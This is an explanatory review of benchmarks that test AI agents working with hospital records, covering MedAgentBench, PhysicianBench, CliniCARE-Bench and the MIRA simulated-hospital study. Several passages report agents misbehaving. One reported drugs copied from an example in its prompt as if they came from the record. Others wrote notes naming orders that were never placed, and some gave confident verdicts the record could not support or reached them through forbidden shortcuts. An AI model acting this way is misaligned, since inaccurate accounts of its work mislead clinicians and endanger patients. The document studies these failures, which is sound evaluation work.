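| Type of conversation | Average success | Right at least once in five | Right all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user adds conditions one by one | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% |
| The user changes course depending on the answers | 35.8% | 66.2% | 7.5% |

A clinician would normally ask once, so the average is the best estimate of the result they would get. The last column shows how many tasks a hospital could rely on the agent to do every time. The agents' own randomness was turned down, so the differences between attempts came from the simulated user's wording. For example, an agent that had just listed patients with diabetes might correctly answer "How many of those are over 65?" but count everyone in the database if the question was phrased slightly differently.

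When o4-mini and another leading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed a task all five times, the most common reason (52% of cases) was that they didn't match the user's words to the terms in the database. For example, the agent might search for warfarin and miss entries under its brand name, Coumadin. Medical knowledge was the problem in only 15% of these failures. The models could probably identify Coumadin as warfarin in a written exam, but might still not search for both names.

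The inconsistency persisted in somewhat newer models. *EHR-Complex* (2026) reports that strong models solved about 62% of tasks in a single run but fewer than 53% in all four runs, even with randomness set to its minimum. For GPT-4.1, an older model, 41% of failures came from faulty query logic and 32% from looking up the wrong medical code.

### A test inside a working hospital

*EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to patient data at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link language models to outside tools. The researchers built five fixed tools, such as one that fetches laboratory results for a given patient and period. The model only had to choose a tool and fill in the details, rather than write its own queries.

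The researchers tested the model on eight past patients who had received vancomycin, an antibiotic, for a bloodstream infection. They set six tasks based on the work of the hospital's infection control team and ran each one ten times. The model always chose the right tool. It always found a patient's latest weight and current antibiotics, and it was nearly perfect on the other simple tasks.

Most of the remaining mistakes were in handling dates or interpreting long results. When looking for the white blood cell count closest to the start of treatment, the model sometimes searched such a long period that it hit the limit on the number of results, and sometimes searched only the day treatment started and missed the nearest value. For one patient, it got this wrong in five of ten runs. It did worst at counting the days of vancomycin treatment after the patient's blood cultures became negative,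 and for some patients it was wrong in all ten runs.

A rarer but more worrying error occurred when the antibiotic data were unavailable. The model reported that the patient was receiving ceftriaxone and vancomycin, having copied both names from an example in its instructions. All eight patients had received vancomycin, so a busy doctor might well have believed the answer.

*EHR-MCP* is good evidence that fixed tools can prevent some of the errors seen in *FHIR-AgentBench*, because the model never has to provide the hospital's codes or choose the type of entry. But the study was small and avoided some difficulties of live use. Staff supplied each patient's age and sex by hand because the agent had no access to them. The agent also searched a copy of the record that the hospital updated every 24 hours. At nine in the morning, that copy might not contain any potassium results from that day,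 so even a correct query would return yesterday's 3.6 or nothing.

### Separating the search from the reasoning

An agent searching a patient's record may do worse than a model given a written case because it fails to find the relevant facts, or because it loses track or runs out of attempts over many steps. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) separated these two effects in *Synthetic Hospital* by building records for invented patients from medical exam questions.

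They tested three models on the same 100 patients in three ways. In the first, the model received the relevant parts of the chart and answered once, as in a text-only evaluation. In the second, it received the same text but worked as an agent, with 13 tools and up to 40 actions. In the third, the agent received only a patient number and had to find everything itself. The table shows GPT 5.3's scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

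| Task | Text supplied, one answer | Agent with text supplied | Agent that searches for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the patient's diagnoses | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Summarise the chart | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Pick out the most relevant sections | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Work out the question behind a scan request | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The difference between the first two columns is the effect of working as an agent, and the difference between the last two is the effect of searching. For summaries and picking out sections, most of the loss came from working as an agent. Across all three models and four tasks, searching lowered scores by at most about 0.05, while working as an agent lowered them by as much as 0.24. Some of that loss had little to do with medicine, because an agent scored zero if it failed to return a readable answer. Failed sessions used more than twice as much text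 as successful ones.

All three models listed diagnoses best when they searched the record themselves. Park and colleagues think this is because the evidence is spread over several hospital visits, and an agent can collect it selectively. A text-only evaluation would have underestimated these agents. The size of the gain is a little suspicious, though, because Llama 4 Scout, by far the weakest of the three when given the text, scored highest when it searched, at 0.89. Later notes in these charts repeat earlier diagnoses in a problem list, so the task may partly reward finding that list.

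The experiment probably makes searching look easier than it is. The researchers didn't simulate missing entries, contradictions or mistakes in the records. One sample patient's chart has 34 sections, whereas a typical patient in *FHIR-AgentBench* has 9,000 entries. All three models are also now dated. The results suggest that for a short, tidy record, ordinary software could collect the text and a model could then answer in one step, at least when the hospital knows in advance which facts the task needs.

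### When the record can't settle the question

Sometimes the record doesn't contain the answer, and the agent should recognize that. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 750 cases from real hospital records. Each case includes a question about a patient's past care, which the agent must answer with yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous.

One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to work out the patient's normal level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and compare it with every level in the 48 hours after the scan. It also needs the time of the scan, not the order, and should check this against the radiologist's written report where it can. The agent can answer yes from one high level, but it needs at least two levels to answer no,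 because a single normal sample could have been taken before or after the peak. If the patient was already on long-term dialysis, the usual thresholds don't apply and the case is ambiguous.

The 16 systems in the study gave the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. The researchers then counted a verdict only if the agent had also avoided a list of forbidden shortcuts, such as using the time of an order as the time of a scan or relying on a billing code alone. Scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and the ranking changed. GPT-5.5 fell the least, to 71.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7% to 57.9%. A hospital comparing these two on accuracy alone would have seen a gap of about three points, but the gap was more than 13 points when verdicts reached through shortcuts were excluded.

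All 16 systems gave definite answers too often. They answered yes or no in 21% to 55% of cases where the record couldn't settle the question, and declined to answer in only 7% to 17% of cases where it could. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely to answer when it shouldn't, but it also consulted the smallest share of the necessary parts of the record (69%, against 82% or more for almost every other system). It may have reported missing data partly because it hadn't checked those parts of the record.

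Running an agent again wouldn't expose most of these errors. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 of the cases, and the systems gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 14% to 21% of them. When Claude Opus 4.8 used more computation, writing 72% more text per case, its accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, well within chance.

Some of the verdicts the test treats as correct are uncertain. Three AI models voted on each case, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. In a sample, clinicians agreed with every unanimous verdict but with only 75% of those decided by two votes to one. If that rate holds for all 183 split decisions, clinicians would disagree with about 46 verdicts, or 6% of the test, and even a perfect agent might score only about 94%. GPT-5.5 was one of the three voters, which may have raised its score slightly. The systems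 tested are a generation behind the newest models. Current agents may well be more accurate, but *HealthAgentBench* doesn't measure whether they have become better at declining to answer.

In one case, a patient with cirrhosis, a severe liver disease, came into hospital with confusion caused by liver failure and fluid in the abdomen. An infection in that fluid can bring on such confusion, and a doctor has to draw off some of the fluid with a needle to check for one. The record contained no sign that anyone had done this, so the right verdict was "not enough data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, and seven of them stated that there was no infection. GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out that the test was missing but still answered "no". The three systems that gave the right verdict met none of the criteria for a sound investigation. Searching the record could not have supplied the missing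 result, because someone first had to order the test and take the sample.

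## Turning a decision into an order

To order a test or a drug, a clinical agent sends a structured message to the hospital's record system, which either files or rejects it. In the FHIR standard, drug orders use a MedicationRequest, and blood tests, scans and referrals use a ServiceRequest. A doctor who reads only the agent's written plan doesn't see this message, which can be wrong even if the plan is right.

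### What an order contains

Under the dosing rule in *MedAgentBench*, the woman with a potassium level of 3.2 needs 30 milliequivalents (mEq) of oral potassium. The table shows the main parts of that order in simplified form, with an invented example of an error in each. The drug code comes from the benchmark.

| Part of the order | Correct entry | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Address on the server | `/fhir/MedicationRequest` | `/fhir/`, which the server refuses |
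| Type of entry | MedicationRequest | Observation, which records a measurement and orders nothing |
| Patient | 1234 | Another patient's number |
| Status | Active | Draft, so nobody acts on it |
| Drug | 40032-917-01 (oral potassium) | The code for a different product |
| Dose | 30 mEq | 30 tablets |
| Route | By mouth | Into a vein |
| Timing | Once, today | Three times a day |

The agent could write "give 30 mEq of potassium by mouth today" in its note in all eight cases, and a grader who read only the notes would mark them all correct.

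The server catches only some of these errors. The FHIR standard requires a drug order to have a status, a stated intent, a drug and a patient, but not a dose. A server that applied only the standard's rules would accept a potassium order with no dose, or a well-formed order for the wrong patient. Hospital software and pharmacists add further checks.

Treating the woman takes more than one order. The potassium task in *MedAgentBench* also requires a blood test at eight the next morning, ordered as a ServiceRequest with its own time and code (2823-3 in LOINC). If the agent omits it, she gets her tablets but nobody checks whether they worked. Stopping a drug also means writing to the record. To stop her diuretic, the agent would have to change the status of the existing order, because a sentence in a note wouldn't stop the nurse from giving the next dose.

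### A test that accepts orders without filing them

Jiang and colleagues wrote 300 tasks of ten types. Half of the tasks only require the agent to look something up. The other half, made up of five types, can require it to change the record: noting a blood pressure, requesting an orthopaedic referral, replacing magnesium, replacing potassium, and repeating a test of long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) if the last one is more than a year old. The agent has eight rounds to finish. It receives the relevant codes and dosing rules with the task, as if the hospital's administrators had supplied them, so it avoids most of the searching for codes that caused agents to fail in *FHIR-AgentBench*.

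The best of 12 models in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks, including 85.33% of the look-up tasks but only 54.00% of those that could change the record. Gemini 1.5 Pro came fourth overall but did best on tasks that could change the record, completing 71.33%, so a hospital that wanted an agent to place orders would have done better to choose it than the model with the top overall score. Many failures had nothing to do with medicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid requests in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped them in code markers despite instructions not to.

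*MedAgentBench* never files the agent's orders. The record server takes about 90 seconds to start, and Jiang and colleagues didn't want to restart it after every task to undo the agent's changes. Their software therefore passes the agent's searches to the server but holds back its orders. It checks only that each order is a message the computer can parse, then tells the agent that the order succeeded. Afterwards, hand-written rules check the contents of the message. This is a much stricter test than grading a note, but it can't show that a record system would have accepted the order.

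In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same server software by sending an identical ServiceRequest to two addresses that agents had used. The server created the order sent to the address ending in `/ServiceRequest` (web code 201) but rejected the one sent to the shorter address, `/fhir/` (code 400). In *MedAgentBench*, an agent gets the same success message either way, so it has no reason to try again.

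The false success message probably hasn't inflated the scores, since none of the 251 passing runs that Bellibatlu and colleagues collected used an address the server would refuse. The message is more likely to make agents look worse than they'd be in a hospital, where a real error message would give them a chance to correct the address. Bellibatlu and colleagues also point out that a refused order leaves nothing to undo, so the test could pass refusals on to agents without restarting the server.

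Only three of the test's 300 tasks require a drug order, according to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026). The magnesium and potassium tasks make up 60 of the 300, but in nearly all of them the patient's level is normal or there is no recent result, and the agent should not prescribe anything. An agent that never prescribed would fail at most three tasks, or 1%, for that reason. The 54% therefore mostly measures recording blood pressures, ordering referrals and repeat tests, and knowing when to do nothing. Withholding unneeded potassium is a useful skill, but it's weak evidence that the agent can write the order when a patient needs it.

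### What better tools fixed

*MedAgentBench v2* (Chen, Postelnik and colleagues) kept the test environment and rebuilt the agent. The original agent had to write out each web request in full, and a small punctuation error could make it fail. The new agent had a separate tool for each kind of request. The agent supplied the necessary details, and the tool built the request. It also had a calculator and a tool for submitting its final answer in the right format. A longer prompt included directions to plan before acting and to check every condition in the instruction before placing an order.

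The new agent, which used GPT-4.1 for reasoning, completed 91% of the original tasks, a gain of 21 points. GPT-4.1 was newer than any model in the first comparison, so the tools may not explain the whole gain. But the earlier failures were mostly malformed requests and badly formatted answers, which the tools were built to prevent.

Chen and colleagues then gave the agent a memory. After a failed task, a language model compared the agent's response with the correct one and wrote a short lesson, which the researchers added to the agent's prompt. This raised the success rate to 98%. Some lessons were as much about the benchmark's conventions as about good practice. For example, the HbA1c task has no instruction for patients who have never had an HbA1c test, and the agent learned that the graders expected it to order one. A hospital could teach an agent its own conventions in the same way, but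 somebody would have to check the lessons.

The agent's misunderstanding of the potassium task was more serious. It was told to order potassium if the level was low and to "pair this order" with a blood test the next morning, but it sometimes ordered the blood test for patients with normal potassium. Chen and colleagues admit that a human might misread the instruction too. A needless blood test does little harm, but the same misreading of "if" in another instruction could lead to a needless drug.

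The agent succeeded in 88.67% of 300 new tasks, which the researcher who ran it hadn't seen beforehand. In two of the failures, an order that should have ended stayed active. In one type of task, the patient had duplicate orders for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the agent had to stop the older one. It failed to identify that it could do this in FHIR by submitting a MedicationRequest with a cancelled status. In another, it had to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. It cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-sickness drug, but missed a second order that had no code and named the drug only in free text.

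The approach also works for smaller models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, had a language model review an agent's practice runs step by step and turn them into general rules, such as how to calculate a patient's age or which details a request needs. During a new task, the software looks up the most relevant rule and adds it to the prompt. On *MedAgentBench*, this raised a 30-billion-parameter model's success rate by 22.67 percentage points without retraining. The agent also ended every task properly, though not always with the right answer.

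Kameron Black, a physician who worked on both versions of *MedAgentBench*, told Stanford HAI that newer models had improved by "a surprising amount", especially once the researchers accounted for specific error patterns. That fits the results from both teams. When an agent fails because it can't format a request, engineers can often fix the problem within months. But these tasks are short, and their instructions spell out nearly everything the agent has to decide.

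### Checking the record afterwards

In *PhysicianBench*, released in May 2026, the server does file the agent's orders. Each task runs on a fresh copy of the server, which the software deletes afterwards, so one agent's orders can't affect the next test. When the agent has finished, a program searches the record for the orders the agent should have placed. For example, if a patient needs a strong statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug), the program looks for a MedicationRequest with a suitable drug name, dose and frequency. It ignores anything dated before the task, so the agent gets no credit for an order a doctor had already placed.

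The 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist a question and the specialist reads the patient's record and writes back. They cover 21 specialties and take an average of 27 tool calls, far more than the eight rounds in *MedAgentBench*. The developers altered the records to protect patients' privacy, and 11 physicians reviewed the tasks and grading criteria. Since a specialist had already answered each question, the reviewers mainly had to check that the task still matched that answer.

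Each task has several checkpoints, 670 in total, of four types:

- Data retrieval: did the agent find the facts it needed?
- Clinical reasoning: did it interpret them correctly and choose a suitable plan?
- Action execution: does the right order exist in the record?
- Documentation: is the written note complete and safe?

A program checks the orders, and a language model grades most of the reasoning and the notes against a rubric. For calculated values such as risk scores, the language model extracts the agent's number and a program compares it with the correct one. The agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

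GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks in a single attempt, averaged over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with 31.7%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%. On the 26 tasks that were mainly about prescribing, GPT-5.5 scored 41.0%. The all-or-nothing rule lowers these scores considerably. Tasks had 6.7 checkpoints on average, so an agent that passed 89% of checkpoints would complete only about 46% of the tasks if its failures fell at random. A doctor supervising such an agent would often find mostly sound work with one thing missing, which might be the order itself.

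The leaderboard on the *PhysicianBench* website lists only the original 12 models, not newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5, so current agents probably score higher than these.

The developers studied two models closely, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The most common execution failure in these models is what the developers call an "output gap", in which the note names the right drug, scan or referral but the record contains no matching order. This is the clearest evidence that a text-only evaluation can miss a failure to act, because a grader reading the note would give it full marks. A busy doctor might also assume from the note that the scan or referral had been ordered.

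Some of these gaps may result from how the instructions are given. The tasks typically ask the agent to write a plan and save it to a file, while a separate prompt contains the general instruction to use the ordering tools. An agent might reasonably treat the plan as the finished work and leave the orders to a doctor. In a hospital, that misunderstanding would be safer than the opposite one, provided the doctor knew that the orders still had to be placed.

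*PhysicianBench* also makes ordering simpler than it often is in practice. To order a drug, the agent gives a tool the patient's number, the drug's name, a dose and a frequency, and the tool builds the message. Doctors place orders by clicking through screens, where they can fill in everything correctly and then forget to sign. *SimEHR*, an imitation of such software by the Stanford research group HealthRex, gives an agent only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. It is a preview with one demonstration task, but the group plans to run a version of *PhysicianBench* in it.

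### The patient with adrenal insufficiency

The developers print one case in full that shows how different kinds of failure can combine. A 69-year-old woman has adrenal insufficiency, meaning her adrenal glands produce too little of the hormone cortisol, and she takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it. She writes to her specialist that she has fatigue, little appetite, unstable blood pressure and a racing heart. The agent has to decide whether her dose is adequate and write a plan.

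The plan depends on why her adrenal glands are failing. In primary adrenal insufficiency, or Addison's disease, the glands are damaged and usually also stop making aldosterone, a hormone that keeps salt in the body. In the secondary form, the glands don't get the signal to make cortisol, but they still make aldosterone. According to a telephone note in her record, she has the secondary form, caused by steroid eye drops and opioids.

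Claude Opus 4.6 found this note and called it "very informative". It then wrote a plan for primary adrenal insufficiency, mainly because a blood test showed high renin, which rises when the body is short of aldosterone. The plan recommended starting fludrocortisone, a substitute for aldosterone. The patient doesn't need this drug, which can raise her blood pressure, lower her potassium and make her retain fluid. The plan also raised her hydrocortisone to 20 mg a day, which is within the normal range for replacement.

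The agent passed two of the six checkpoints, presumably those for the new hydrocortisone dose and for a plan in case her symptoms didn't improve. It failed the execution checkpoint because it hadn't ordered a referral to a cardiologist. The developers count this as an output gap and say the agent's plan named an urgent referral. But the printed plan says to refer her only if her blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks, so it gave the agent no referral to order that day. Waiting may well have been wrong, but that would be a mistake in reasoning, which the test records as a failure of execution.

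### Running the same task again

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Pass@k makes sense for a programmer who can test ten versions of a program and keep the one that works. A patient gets the order from whichever attempt the hospital runs, so pass^k is more useful for clinical agents.

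GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the *PhysicianBench* tasks in all three runs. If it had a 46.3% chance of success on every task, it should have completed only about 10% in all three (0.463³ = 0.099). The actual figure is higher because the tasks vary in difficulty, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at some nearly every time and at others almost never.

The reported scores are enough to reconstruct how many tasks fell into each group. The developers report a pass@3 of 57.4%, which can't be a simple count, because a count out of 100 tasks would give a whole-number percentage. It matches an estimate based on each task's success rate over the three runs. If c runs succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in three is 1 − (1 − c/3)³. Only one set of counts fits all three scores of 57.4%, 46.3% and 28%.

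| Successful runs out of three | Tasks, if all were equally hard | Tasks, reconstructed for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 | 28 |
| Two | 35 | 21 |
| One | 40 | 13 |
| None | 15 | 38 |

This is more encouraging than the 46.3% figure alone, because a hospital might be able to identify the kinds of task that the agent handles reliably and use it only for those. But one success isn't enough to identify them, since about 40% of GPT-5.5's successful runs came from tasks that it failed at least once. Even three successes in three runs are limited evidence, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would pass all three about half the time.

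Pass^k also counts only whether the agent succeeded, so it doesn't show whether a failing agent repeats the same mistake or places a different wrong order on each run. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this by comparing the orders themselves. They took 50 tasks from *MedAgentBench*, ten of each type that can change the record, and tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card. Each model attempted every task five times with identical inputs at each of two temperatures, 0.05 (almost no randomness) and 0.7 (a common setting), for 1,000 runs in all.

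Four of the six measures compare the orders: whether they differ in any way, whether the agent orders something in only some runs, whether the orders go to different addresses, and whether clinical content such as the code, recorded value or dose differs. The other two measure whether the agent takes the same steps and whether the benchmark's pass-or-fail result stays the same. The table omits the comparison of steps and counts only tasks in which the agent placed an order or recorded a measurement at least once.

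| What differed between five identical runs | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orders, in any way | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 21 | 43 of 43 |
| Whether the agent ordered at all | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 26 of 43 |
| The address | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 12 of 43 |
| The clinical content | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 28 of 43 |
| The verdict | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 21 of 43 |

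At the higher setting, Llama's orders varied in all 43 tasks, but the verdict changed in only 21. In the other 22, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures, although the agent had done different things. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers. Another entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower one, and a third entered 77 there. Anyone who looked up the patient's diastolic pressure could find an alarming 118 or a normal 77, depending on which run the hospital used.

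Running out of time explains few of the missing orders. In the 26 tasks where Llama placed an order in some runs but not others, 72 runs produced no order, and in 61 of these Llama declared that it had finished. Ordering nothing may have been correct in some of these runs, because three of the five task types call for an order only under certain conditions. The researchers didn't separate correct decisions not to order from real omissions.

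The study tested only two models, both tiny by current standards, and both failed most of their runs. Llama passed only 18% at the higher setting. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways, but they found no task in which an agent passed all five times while ordering something materially different, so they haven't shown that a good agent's correct orders vary. They also used the original version of *MedAgentBench*, where agents write requests by hand, and the tools in version 2 would probably prevent most of the wrong addresses.

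However, fixing one fault can expose another. When the researchers reran Qwen at the higher setting with less compression, address errors fell from 8 of 20 tasks to 0 of 22, but the number of tasks in which it placed an order on some runs but not others rose from 4 to 12.

Turning off a model's randomness wouldn't guarantee identical orders either. With the temperature at zero, the two models gave the same answers every time when they handled one request at a time. When the server processed other requests at the same time, as it would in a hospital, the wording of some answers changed. The test used short questions, and in the example described, the recommended action stayed the same.

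Jiang and colleagues scored a single attempt at each task because one wrong action can harm a patient. Bellibatlu and colleagues think the same reasoning calls for repeated runs, since a single attempt can't show how often the wrong action would occur. They seem right, and repeating 300 short tasks isn't expensive, as Chen and colleagues' agent cost less than seven US cents per task.

### Is reasoning or execution the bigger problem?

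*PhysicianBench* offers the best evidence so far on this question because it grades reasoning and execution in the same tasks. The table shows the share of failed checkpoints in each type.

| Type of checkpoint | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.5 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% | 42.5% | 42.5% to 58.3% |
| Action execution | 18.8% | 19.4% | 14.3% to 20.6% |
| Documentation | 18.4% | 28.1% | 13.4% to 28.1% |
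| Data retrieval | 12.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% to 15.2% |

Reasoning accounts for about half of the failures, and the developers conclude that it is the main bottleneck. The share of failures due to execution hardly varies between models, which they take as a sign that turning decisions into orders is a problem largely independent of a model's capability. Both conclusions need some qualification.

The percentages are shares of all failures, so they depend on how many checkpoints of each type the test contains. In the adrenal case, three of the six checkpoints are for reasoning, and the other three types have one each. If every task had that mix, an agent equally likely to fail any checkpoint would have 50% of its failures in reasoning and about 17% in each other category, which is close to the actual averages. One task can't establish the mix for the whole test, but the shares don't show that an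 agent is more likely to fail a reasoning checkpoint than an execution checkpoint.

Execution can improve even when its share of failures stays the same. If one model fails 300 checkpoints and a better one fails 150, and execution accounts for 19% of failures in both cases, execution failures fall from 57 to about 29. GPT-5.5 had fewer failures than Claude Opus 4.6 in every subcategory the developers examined, including the output gap. So better models place their orders more reliably, at roughly the same pace as they improve at everything else.

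By a rough calculation, eliminating every execution failure would raise GPT-5.5's completion rate from 46% to about 54%, while eliminating every reasoning failure would raise it to about 65%. This again assumes that the model passes 89% of the checkpoints and that its failures are spread at random. The real benefit of better reasoning is probably greater, because many documentation failures follow from earlier mistakes, as they did in the adrenal case. On this evidence, developers should work on reasoning first. But even with perfect reasoning, this agent would fail about a third of the tasks, in some cases because it never placed the order.

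The two categories also overlap, because engineering could fix some failures that the test classifies as reasoning. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed a reasoning checkpoint, they more often had the right general idea but left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They rarely reached the wrong conclusion. A good order form could catch some of the omissions by rejecting an order without a dose or by suggesting a follow-up test.

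Execution faults seem easier to repair, judging by the gains from new tools in version 2 of *MedAgentBench*. To close the output gap, a program could compare the agent's note with the record and list any missing orders. Letting the program place those orders automatically would be riskier. In the adrenal case, that would have put a woman with unstable blood pressure on fludrocortisone.

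## Whole cases in simulated hospitals

Each *PhysicianBench* task starts from a question another doctor has already asked. A doctor in an emergency department starts from a patient's complaint and has to work out what to ask, which tests to order, what is wrong and what to do about it. To test an agent on this whole process, researchers have built sandboxes that imitate the patient and the hospital's departments as well as its record system.

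### How a sandbox runs a case

Researchers start with the record of a real patient whose treatment is over. They divide it between a simulated patient and a set of tools that hold the examination findings and test results, and the agent sees only the information it asks for.

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested an agent called MIRA in a sandbox of this kind. They used records from the same Boston hospital as *FHIR-AgentBench*. A case of appendicitis typically runs like this:

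1. MIRA receives the patient's main complaint, such as abdominal pain.
2. It questions the patient in a chat. A second language model answers from the real patient's account of the illness, and says it doesn't know if the account doesn't cover the question.
3. It requests a physical examination, and a tool returns the findings that the real doctor wrote down.
4. It orders blood tests and a scan, and the sandbox returns the real patient's results from the first 24 hours.
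5. It prescribes drugs, searches a list of procedures and requests an operation to remove the appendix.
6. It admits the patient with a diagnosis, which ends the case.

MIRA uses two old OpenAI models, GPT-4o as its reasoning core and o1-preview for planning. Its 11 tools offer more than 85,000 options. Over 80,000 of these are procedure codes, which MIRA finds by searching in ordinary words. The other lists are much shorter, with 246 laboratory tests, 28 urine tests and 176 tests for infections. For listed items such as blood tests, the software stops the model from producing a code that isn't on the list. This prevents many of the invalid requests that agents made in *MedAgentBench*, although the model can still choose the wrong code from the list.

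### MIRA's results

Each of the 574 patients had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), pancreatitis, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, a blood clot in the lung, or pancreatic cancer. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases. It did best on appendicitis, with 146 of 148 correct, and worst on pneumonia (72.4%) and urinary tract infections (77.6%).

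Two groups of doctors in Germany worked through 311 of the same cases. They questioned the same simulated patient and used the same diagnostic tools through a screen designed to resemble hospital software. One group had four board-certified specialists. The other had two specialists and four doctors still in training, one of whom had just passed the licensing exam.

| Measure | MIRA | Board-certified doctors | Mixed group |
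|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Correct diagnosis, pancreatitis only | 95.2% | 78.6% | 61.9% |
| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of the original blood tests requested | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Share of the original scans requested | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA's lead over the board-certified doctors is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of cases. But there were only four doctors, and each case went to just one of them, so one or two doctors who did poorly could have lowered the group's average noticeably.

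Blood tests may explain part of MIRA's lead. MIRA typically requested seven more of the original blood values per patient than the board-certified doctors did. The sandbox offered MIRA these values individually rather than in the usual panels, and the doctors chose theirs from checkboxes. Requesting 36 values, the average number in the original records, would be tedious for a doctor but takes MIRA almost no effort.

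MIRA also chose treatments well by the study's measures. It requested all 124 of the keyhole appendix removals recorded for patients it had diagnosed correctly. Across all conditions, it requested 53.5% of the procedures the real patients had, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified doctors. Its drug choices followed guidelines an average of 35 percentage points more often than theirs, though it didn't always choose antibiotics correctly.

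A board-certified physician then checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no serious drug interactions, doses unsafe for the patient's kidneys, conflicts with allergies, combinations that could disturb the heart's rhythm, or unsafe opioid use. Three patients had overlapping prescriptions, which the physician considered reasonable but not clearly explained. These results are encouraging, but 56 patients are too few to rule out rare harms.

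The 56 patients had 468 prescriptions, including drugs they already took at home. The written dosing instructions were correct in 467. But the structured fields, which hospital software would read, contained 15 wrong routes, 11 wrong doses and 8 wrong units. A grader who read only the instructions would have found one error. In a hospital, a pharmacist would have to notice that the instructions and the structured fields disagreed.

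All 574 patients had really been admitted to hospital, so an agent that admitted everyone would have made no mistakes about admission. Ferber and colleagues therefore wrote 80 further cases of pneumonia and lung clots, in which 38 patients needed admission and 42 could go home. They based the right answers on two standard risk scores but didn't tell MIRA to use them. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed it, but also 3 of the 22 pneumonia patients and 6 of the 20 patients with lung clots who could have gone home. Unnecessary admissions are safer than missed ones, but they would fill beds. The cases were also easier to judge than many real ones, since the researchers had written them to fit the risk scores.

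The researchers also varied the simulated patient, for example by making the patient anxious, convinced of having cancer, or able to speak only German or French. Accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 10 percentage points, most when they changed the patient's sex. Even that largest fall could have been due to chance, after the usual correction for testing six changes at once, and Ferber and colleagues describe MIRA's performance as stable. But with only 80 patients per change, a real fall of several points is still quite possible.

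### What the simulation left out

The simulated patient's answers come from a discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of a hospital stay, when the diagnosis is known. The doctor will have put events in order and left out complaints that turned out not to matter. A real patient with abdominal pain may forget when it started or talk mostly about something else.

When Ferber and colleagues rephrased questions to the simulated patient, its answers stayed consistent 99.4% of the time. A physician read all 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis, and 880 attempts to trick it into doing so also failed. These checks make the comparison with doctors fairer because everyone got the same reliable information, but real patients are less consistent. In Bean and colleagues' study, simulated users did better than real ones.

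Examining the patient meant requesting the examination findings from the record. A real doctor had already pressed on the abdomen, judged whether it was tender and decided what to write down. MIRA had to request these findings, which some of the doctors in the study forgot to do. But it didn't perform the examination itself, a skill with its own diagnostic value.

The choice of cases also made diagnosis easier. The researchers included patients only if the emergency department's diagnosis matched the main diagnosis at discharge. After two physicians reviewed 600 cases, they also removed 26 that lacked information needed for a diagnosis. Both decisions make sense for a fair test. But they mean that the doctors who originally treated these patients had reached the right diagnosis early in every case, while the board-certified doctors in the sandbox were right in 78.1%. Doctors evidently do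 worse in the sandbox than at the bedside on patients like these, so MIRA's higher score doesn't show that it would outperform them in an emergency department.

### What the referees changed

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies as a *Peer Review File*. The reports cover four versions of the article, and several of the harshest criticisms apply only to the first.

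That version compared the agent only with the mixed group. Two referees objected that four doctors in training and two specialists couldn't represent the doctors who normally treat such patients. In response, the researchers recruited the four board-certified doctors. MIRA's lead in diagnosis is 9.7 points over this stronger group, compared with 16.7 over the mixed group.

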